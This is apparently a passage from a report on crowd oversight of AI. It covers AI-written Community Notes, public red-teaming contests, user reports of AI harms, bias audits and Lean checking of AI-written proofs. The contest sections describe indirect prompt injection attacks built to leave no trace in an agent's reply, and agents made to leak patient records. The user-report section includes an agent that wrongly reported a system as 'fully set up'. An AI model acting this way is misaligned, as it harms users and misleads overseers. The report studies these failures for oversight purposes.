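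Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. Many thought AI writers could make Community Notes faster and extend its coverage, but they feared invented sources, fluently written errors and ignorance of local politics. These opinions are based on using other AI tools and come from people whose work Community Notes partly replaces.

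An audit wouldn't take much work. If 5% of shown AI notes contain a serious error, checking 500 of them at random would normally estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. At 15 minutes a note, this would take 125 hours. Also checking human notes on the same posts would show whether AI notes are more or less accurate, which matters more to X than the error rate alone. The auditors would have to open the sources and shouldn't know who wrote each note.

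### Half the notes from one source

Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, and Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts. Indicator's description of the people behind AI notes as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" therefore now looks wrong, as does R Street's belief that the most productive AI writers belonged to small operators, often individuals.

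The company that runs the scoring algorithm also writes about half of the notes that pass it. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer gets no private access and follows the same rules as other AI writers, and they have published its code. This makes favouritism easier to detect, but it doesn't make the notes more independent of one another. An error in one model could now appear in a large share of all notes, whereas human writers would have made a variety of mistakes.

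Grok may also influence the human writers and raters. Many users reply to a post to ask Grok whether it is true, and X treats such questions as a sign that the post might need a note. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok. A rater who asks Grok to check one of the Community Writer's notes is consulting a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

It is hard to tell whether human writers are losing interest, as Li and colleagues feared. People wrote about as many notes as before up to March 2026. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer joined. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of the notes shown, as it had in June, everyone else combined was producing about 11% fewer shown notes than people had a year earlier.

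Miller and colleagues nevertheless consider AI notes an addition to human ones, because no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a shown note. They take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. If so, some of those people would have written a note if the AI had not. This division of labour is sensible as long as the same people keep rating notes and stay practised enough at research to recognise a bad one.

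None of these studies measured whether notes are becoming more alike, the last of the four predicted problems. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than human ones, harder to read and less likely to cite posts on X. With one system writing half of the notes shown, readers probably see less variety than before.

### Letting volunteers suggest changes

Most raters can only accept or reject an AI note, which gives its writer little guidance on what to fix. In February 2026 X introduced "collaborative notes", in which an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes in their own words. Grok can then write a new version, which starts with no ratings.

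*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The researchers used an AI model to sort the written suggestions, after checking its labels against their own. About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% argued about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Another 5% objected to any use of AI.

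Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording or format, but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Final versions got higher helpfulness scores than first drafts, and notes that went through more versions improved more.

The researchers looked at 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion to find out which suggestions helped. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a claim gained about 0.085 more in score than the others, a fair amount when a note needs 0.40 to appear. Suggestions that included a link or could otherwise be checked didn't lead to larger gains, as one would expect them to if the score tracked accuracy closely.

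Some of the improvement may not be real. A draft that scores badly partly through bad luck will tend to score better next time, even if the new version is no better. The raters also changed, since only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Showing the old and new versions to separate random groups of raters would avoid both problems.

X showed 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while ordinary AI notes had 12 and human notes had 23. Collaborative notes may also have covered harder or less popular subjects, because 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying some ratings over from one version to the next, using people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion had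 shifted.

Detailed criticism is probably the most useful feedback volunteers can give an AI system, but few provide it. Of those who rated collaborative notes, 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves, and they tended to have stronger political leanings than other raters. A company that wanted this kind of feedback on all its AI's output would soon run out of willing volunteers.

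### Showing notes by precedent

AI writers have made notes plentiful, so ratings are now the scarce resource. Laprevotte proposes showing notes by precedent, a way to get more verdicts from the same number of ratings.

The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each political camp: how strongly the camp supports the note, how strongly it opposes it, how many of its members rated it, and how many of those raters have strong leanings. It adjusts support and opposition for how generous each rater usually is, and it limits how much any one rating can count. A new note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five previously shown notes.

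A note must pass three safeguards. It needs support worth at least about eight typical ratings. It fails if any note that raters had rejected did at least as well on all eight measures. It must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either camp. An extra helpful rating can't make a note disappear, as it can under X's formula.

Laprevotte tested the rule on X's past data, using notes from before 10 November 2025 as precedents and applying the rule to the 857,256 notes that followed. The rule would have shown 105,019 notes, including about three-quarters of the 91,670 that X showed. When both showed a note, the rule would have shown it sooner 69% of the time. The median gain was 0.9 hours, but the average was 9.3 hours because X takes very long to show some notes.

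But the rule decides on many notes early, and about a third of the 35,945 notes it would have added would no longer have qualified once all their ratings were in. If X waited until each note's status locked, the rule would add only 22,351 notes. Of the "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings that randomly chosen raters gave those notes, 91.0% were "helpful", almost exactly the same share as for X's own choices. X could instead show notes early and remove those that later failed, but some readers would already have seen them.

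A replay can't show how people would have behaved under the new rule, because once a note is public, many more people see it and may rate it differently. The rule also makes it easier for coordinated accounts to get a bad note shown, which matters more when an AI writer can supply them with as many candidate notes as they like.

The rule may be less safe for AI notes than for human ones. Its precedents date from when people wrote nearly all the notes, and it treats the same ratings as equally good evidence whoever the author is. If AI writers have learned to get those ratings with less accurate notes, the rule would show their notes sooner and after fewer ratings. The random raters' approval wouldn't necessarily reveal that the notes were less accurate.

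R Street would address the shortage more directly by adding AI raters. Several models, trained on ratings from people with different politics, would assess each note first. X would label their ratings and give them less weight than human ones. This could produce enough ratings. But the Community Writer already screens its drafts with models trained on past ratings, and AI raters trained on the same data would tend to misjudge the same notes.

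## Public contests to find harmful AI behaviour

Harmful AI behaviour is often harder to review than the few sentences a Community Notes rater judges, because a system may behave well until somebody gives it a particular kind of request. A crowd therefore has to provoke the behaviour before it can judge it. Deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its faults is called red-teaming. Since 2023, several organisations have opened red-teaming to the public, usually as a contest with prizes.

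### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

The first large trial took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each person had 50 minutes and a list of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to get a sum wrong, invent a place, or call one group of people less valuable than another. Independent judges awarded points for successful submissions, and the top three contestants each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

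Contestants made 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that 76% of those about faulty arithmetic succeeded, as did 61% of those about invented geography and 45% of those about legal misinformation. Attempts to get a model to rank one group of people below another succeeded only 24% of the time, and attempts to get it to excuse human rights violations succeeded 20% of the time. The chatbots of 2023 were easier to push into saying something false than into breaking their own rules.

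One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts, but questions containing a false assumption worked much better. When a contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar isn't a significant producer. Ordinary users ask questions like this by accident. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs.

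It is less clear what the developers did with the results. No developer seems to have published a list of faults it fixed because of the event. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the organisers' report, which suggests using the conversations as a benchmark, for example to measure how often a model refuses requests. But the data didn't identify which developer's model had written each reply, and some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra safety filters. Even with labels, there would have been only about 16 submissions for each combination of model and challenge.

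The 2024 event was meant to produce findings that a developer could act on. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, they had to show that the model's public documentation needed correcting, so they looked for general flaws instead of single bad replies. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports qualified. This made the findings more likely to be used, but it also let the developer judge reports of flaws in its own model.

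### Two thousand people against 22 AI agents

AI agents can do harm through their actions as well as through what they write. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public contest to find harmful behaviour in agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports the results. Contestants tested 22 AI models, whose names they didn't know, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's information. In another, the agent sold insulin and was supposed to obey a legal price limit.

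Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those attempts produced the policy violation targeted in the scenario. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

Checking the crowd's 62,000 successes by hand would take about 2,000 hours, at two minutes each. AI systems therefore made the first decision on each submission, and contestants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. This was sensible, but it means people probably never checked most of the successes.

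The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. When they ran these on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest, a single attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that larger or more capable models weren't consistently harder to break. Gray Swan planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private, partly so that developers couldn't train their models to resist only the known attacks.

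### The contests become routine

A second contest, with results published in March 2026, tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

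Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received all the data. CAISI, the American institute, will use the data to improve its own security tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Models may also be getting harder to attack. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody has shown that the contest caused this improvement.

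Gray Swan has since held the contest repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

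The company uses attacks from these contests to test new models. In November 2026, for example, it estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past safeguards against chemical misuse in GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance in Gemini 4 Neon. Finding attacks is a much better use of people's time than reading every output, because once someone discovers an attack, software can try it on every later model. But the collection goes out of date as developers learn to block old attacks and attackers invent new ones.

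### Harms that people report without a contest

People also discover harmful behaviour while using AI for their own purposes, which researchers call everyday auditing. Nobody gives these users a task or tells them what counts as a failure, so they can report problems that contest organisers haven't thought of.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI, including fears about it. The model selected 575,000 posts. In a small check, about 70% of the selected posts contained such accounts or fears, so the true number is probably nearer 400,000. The researchers then had the model sort the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without giving it any existing list of AI risks.

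The researchers compared the result with an expert list of 24 risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these and partly covered eight. They also included several harms missing from the expert list, such as unpredictable pay set by algorithms for gig workers and extra work for employees whose managers had adopted AI too early.

About 8,500 posts described grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent in the expert lists they reviewed, although some researchers had already written about the problem. These posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The increases were visible within days, far sooner than experts would normally update a risk list. But Rowe and colleagues analysed the posts afterwards,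 so they haven't shown that anyone would have recognised the signal and acted on it at the time.

Reddit users wrote much less about concentration of power or weapons development. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person posting, and it is hard to experience a shift in political power as something a chatbot did to you. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population, and nobody checked whether their stories were true. The posts are therefore weak evidence of what happened, though they are a good guide to what to investigate.

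### A crowd audit of bias

Some harms become visible only when somebody compares many people's experiences. Suppose an AI travel agent books slower flights for members of one ethnic group because it assumes they want to save money. Each customer sees one reasonable booking and no sign of the bias.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write scenarios from everyday life. In each scenario, the model played 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups, and each character chose between two reasonable actions. The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They paid 500 Americans to compare pairs drawn from 306 of these scenarios and choose which one more urgently needed a review for bias.

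When different participants judged the same pair of cases, they chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet their 8,010 choices together placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, while random choices would have produced about 17 such cases.

Specialists who audit AI decisions have focused on settings such as hiring and criminal justice, and they often judge a case by the size of the gap between groups. The crowd gave high priority to cases from 16 of 17 areas of daily life, and the size of the gap mattered only for political groups. Participants were more concerned when every character in a group made the same choice, or when the decision had serious consequences. One participant noticed that Native Americans were made to look less sociable than Hispanic people in a scenario about visiting a tent at a fishing tournament, which an auditor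 who looked only at important decisions would probably have skipped.

But participants also excused stereotypes they believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Gender cases received the lowest priority overall, even when all the non-binary characters behaved identically. Adding more participants wouldn't correct this if they shared the stereotype.

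### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A contest can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure happens in normal use, because contestants choose the inputs most likely to cause it.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. Someone would need to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing an example. A skilled contestant might produce one in an hour, and might be just as quick if the true rate were one in ten million. If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day at the higher rate and one at the lower rate.

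Contest percentages also depend on what the organisers count. In the second Gray Swan contest, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those that contestants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. Contestants could also read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as real-world frequencies.

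The bias audit has the same limitation, because it was designed to find cases of bias rather than to measure how common they are. The researchers started with 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, and found cases in 506 of them. That 63% is not an estimate of how often AI agents are biased in everyday situations, because when a combination produced no significant gap, the software could write a new scenario and try again up to three times. With four tries at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce a "significant" gap in up to about 19% of combinations. Most of the cases do seem to be real, because two other AI models showed largely the same patterns.

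A contest cannot prove that no failures remain. In the second Gray Swan contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Contestants never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, but they made only about 320 attempts per scenario on that model. Even if each attempt had been an independent random trial, 320 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

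Organisers could roughly estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search separately and comparing their findings, as with the two AI detectors on Wikipedia. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the easy faults.

To estimate how often an AI behaves harmfully in normal use, somebody has to examine a random sample of real conversations. Usually only the developer has these, and it can't simply publish users' private messages for volunteers to read.

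### What prizes buy

The contests differed greatly in how much they paid:

| Contest | Prizes per participant | Attempts per participant |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | $6 | 8 conversations |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | $86 | 900 |
| Gray Swan, published 2026 | $86 | 585 |

These are averages, and most contestants presumably won nothing. The Gray Swan contests also lasted weeks, while DEF CON contestants had less than an hour. Still, few unpaid volunteers would probably make 900 attempts to break the same kind of system. The second Gray Swan contest offered about a quarter of the first's prize money and attracted about a quarter as many people, which may be a coincidence but suggests that prizes affect turnout.

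Successful attacks were cheap, at about $3 each in 2025 and $5 in the second contest. But the number of successful attacks overstates the number of different faults. The benchmark drawn from the second contest includes 63 nearly identical attacks from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Prizes for the total number of successes, which Gray Swan offered in 2025, encourage people to repeat an attack that works instead of looking for a new one.

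Organisers could pay more for successful attacks on the strongest models, because developers may learn more from one of these than from dozens of easier ones. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks found on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

Novelty also affects participation. About 2,500 people queued on the opening day at DEF CON in 2023, when the event was new and had White House support. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural". It had 495 participants, although its task was arguably more useful.

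Open contests also don't automatically attract people who know about every kind of harm. Singapore's government helped organise a contest in late 2024 because existing red-teaming was mostly "Western-focused", according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. A contest open to everyone online might have attracted more people, but few of them would have recognised insulting stereotypes in the regional languages.

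Prize-seekers are better than volunteers at repetitive searching, and they produce evidence that a developer can rerun. Contest results are also easier to judge than mass votes, because organisers define a failure in advance, whereas voters just pick the answer they prefer. But contestants have little reason to report problems outside that definition, such as the possibility that people might grieve when a company retires a chatbot, because those reports wouldn't win them money.

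Unpaid users can report harmful AI behaviour, and they don't stop when a contest ends. But their reports are vague, hard to verify and mixed with ordinary complaints. Rowe and colleagues sensibly suggest combining user reports with contests by directing paid contestants' red-teaming towards the fastest-growing complaints.

### What outsiders can't see

Users mostly notice an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, one user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another said an agent had repeatedly called a system "fully set up", and they discovered that part of it had never existed only when they tested it. Users might never post about a small unwanted change that leaves everything working.

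The second Gray Swan contest shows that this is a realistic problem, since most of its scenarios counted only attacks that left no sign in the agent's reply. People might learn what the agent had done from its logs, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these are usually too long and complicated to inspect effectively.

Contests are also poorly suited to finding harm that develops slowly. A 50-minute session is too short for someone to become dependent on a chatbot, and the second Gray Swan contest gave each agent only one turn to misbehave. Neither contest would catch an agent that introduced one subtle error a month into a company's records.

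Public crowds have the most difficulty overseeing AI use inside AI companies, where employees can use unreleased models on private code and data. Organisers can partly get around this. The 2025 contest included several unreleased models under anonymous names, so contestants couldn't identify them. But the contestants attacked those models in simulated settings, so they couldn't discover what an agent was doing with real access to a company's systems. To find that out, people would need to read the company's internal records. The company would choose these people carefully and make them sign confidentiality agreements, so they would no longer be an open crowd, though they might be very good overseers.

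## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

Only a few dozen people may be able to judge whether the proof of a difficult theorem is right, even if anyone can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Thousands of extra volunteers would have been little help in checking the proofs unless they knew the mathematics.

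### What OpenAI posted

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result, which is probably less than the cost of a week of an expert's time.

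One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, so no journal or moderator looked at them first. In August it had told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of some earlier results (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). The October release came with a warning that "some of the unformalized results", those without a computer-checkable proof, "could have issues". The warning is honest, but it leaves readers to find out which results have issues.

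### Volunteers and the sign error

People sorted the papers by subject and picked what interested them, without anyone assigning the checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 of the papers in theoretical computer science and related fields, and marks the groups of papers that have computer-checkable proofs. Leech and colleagues went through some of the biggest results, noting how important each was and which other papers it relied on.

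Other mathematicians objected to being given the job of checking the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Expert reviewers can refuse to work, as Stack Overflow's striking moderators did, and they are much harder to replace.

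On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. It isn't clear whether an outsider or OpenAI noticed the error first. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements, clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

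Together these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This isn't an error rate, because nobody recorded how many of the papers had been read carefully by then. As with Wikipedia's hoaxes, the count leaves out errors nobody has found.

The three withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread when papers build on each other. The release includes a 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. The solution depends on two other papers from the release, and no one had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. Reviewers would do well to start with the papers that many others depend on, but volunteers may prefer the famous ones.

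About 400 of the manuscripts had no computer-checkable code in November. If an expert needs a week to read each one, reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work, and no single expert could do more than a small part of it. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an assessment that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding AI-produced results, which may help, but each workshop can cover only a few papers.

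### How a machine-checked proof works

Software can do most of this checking if somebody translates the proof into a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, normally with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof in Lean, and may cite any theorem already in the library.
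3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic. Other programs can then recheck the proof independently, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains.
4. A person confirms that the formal statement says what the author intended.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of code. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and for any n of at least 3 it rules out

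a^n + b^n = c^n.

But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the code also covers a = b = c = 0, where the equation holds. The formal statement is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as properly written.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too easy to prove would be worse. If the code also required a to be larger than c, then a^n alone would exceed c^n and the equation could never hold. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this, and a careless reader might think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

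Reviewers also have to look for gaps in the proof code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the word "sorry" marks a missing proof, and that Lean still lets later results use the unproved statement. Some commands rely on Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so reviewers have to trust more software. People can find both with a simple search. The main files for the ten results that OpenAI released in August contained neither.

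Lean can have bugs. Xena mentions one in the kernel, which prompted a post-mortem in August 2026, and there may be others. But an error would also have to get past the independent checkers, so a computer-checked proof is still far more reliable than one read by a few tired referees.

Even running the software can be difficult. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at the proof's 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check worked only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

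### From every line to a few definitions

Formal verification can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. The formal statement for the zeta function paper is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A reviewer who trusts Lean and Mathlib can read those nine lines instead of 199 pages. More people can do this, because understanding the statement takes much less expertise than following the argument. Someone else has already repeated the computer check.

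Reviewers don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof either. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes de Moura on how Lean lets mathematicians who have never met fill in missing parts of the same proof. If Lean accepts a step from a sockpuppet, that step is as good as anyone else's. The manipulation that ruined Croatian Wikipedia would achieve very little here, except perhaps in arguments over definitions.

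Reviewers have less to check when a theorem uses definitions from Mathlib, because people have already checked them. Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). When a theorem needs concepts that Mathlib lacks, reviewers must also check the new definitions. For example, one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code for the statement alone, according to Xena.

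A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, from the company Axiom, falls in between. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. At one minute per line, a reviewer would need about 93 hours to read those lines and more than 4,000 hours to read all the code. But when Xena's post appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

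The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. The proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much makes the theorem easier to prove.

About 42% of OpenAI's manuscripts had Lean code in the first days, and about 45% by mid-November. People sometimes overstated what this meant. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says OpenAI had formalized 300 "top-line results", while Leech and colleagues described the code as complete certificates of correctness. But Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof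 of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena adds that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same problem.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is almost no evidence that formal checking works. All three were withdrawn because of the same error, and if that error had occurred in a manuscript at random, there was a 55% chance that the manuscript would have no code.

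By mid-November, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically compared all the formal statements with the papers. If each comparison took an hour, all 290 would take one person about seven weeks. A few would take much longer, but the total would still be far less than the eight years needed to read the proofs. Even a quick check may not get done unless somebody is assigned to it, so OpenAI could reasonably have paid for this one before publishing.

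Writing formal proofs has also become much faster. People spent about 20 work-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Anthropic's system produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers. It therefore seems fair to ask authors, human or AI, to supply a formal proof themselves.

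Rushing to formalize mathematics is risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in formal proof warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage". If AI writes the libraries as well as the proofs, and nobody checks the libraries' definitions, every later statement that uses those definitions becomes harder to trust.

### arXiv's moderators and limits on submissions

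Most mathematicians and physicists post new papers on arXiv, a website where volunteer moderators first check that each paper is on topic and looks like real research. The moderators don't check proofs, but even this light review takes up their time, and AI has made papers much quicker to write.

One way to protect moderators is to limit how many papers each person may submit. At two papers a month, one account would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

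A limit of two papers a month per person can't hold down the total if AI helps many more people write a paper or two. It affects only people who would have submitted more than two, and 20,000 people submitting two each would still produce 40,000 a month. Co-authors can also get around it by taking turns as the submitter.

The limit is also unfair to some careful researchers, since it treats a good third paper the same as a thin one. Exempting papers whose main theorem has a formal proof would protect readers from false theorems, but it wouldn't do much about thin papers, which may be correct. A Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem is worthwhile. With AI writing the proofs, the exemption might even encourage people to submit more trivial results.

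### Outputs that carry their own evidence

Open review scales best when an output comes with evidence that strangers can easily check. Finding the factors of a very large number may take months of computing, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. A formal proof is nearly as good, though someone must still check that the statement it proves is the intended one. Tests for computer code are weaker evidence, because a program may pass them all and still do something harmful that nobody thought to test for. A quotation lets a reviewer quickly check a factual claim against its source, but the source may be wrong.

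This kind of evidence eases the two constraints that limited crowds elsewhere. Each review takes less time, so the same volunteers can cover more outputs. More people can also review, because they no longer have to be as expert as the author.

Medical judgement has no equivalent of Lean. A doctor can eventually see whether a patient recovered, but one recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good. If one treatment works for 70% of patients and another for 60%, most patients who get the worse one will still recover. A trial would need about 350 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and many medical decisions are too particular for such a trial.

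Policy advice is even harder to check. If a government follows an AI system's plan for pension reform, the results may take decades to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under a different plan. People also disagree about what the reform should achieve, so deciding what they want is a large part of the problem. In mathematics, the reviewer's remaining task is to confirm that a statement, which may be nine lines long, says what the author meant.

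Volunteers can still easily check some parts of such advice, such as the arithmetic in a pension plan, the laws the plan relies on, or whether two drugs are safe together. An AI system could also attach predictions with dates, so that people can later see how often it was right. Checking these predictions would catch some bad advice, and developers should ask for them where they can.

Reviewers may assume that an entire answer is correct because the parts they can check are correct. A medical answer could contain ten accurate quotations and a sound calculation and still recommend the wrong treatment. A reader who checked those parts might trust it more than an answer with no evidence. Similarly, someone might see the Lean code beside the paper on Lech's conjecture and assume that a computer had verified the main theorem.

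## When AI systems are tuned to win approval: Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o

Reviewers who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Developers train AI systems on reviewers' approval, so a system may learn to look right more often without becoming more accurate. This became a public problem twice in April 2025. Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models, with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 model. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had started flattering people.

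### How votes become a ranking

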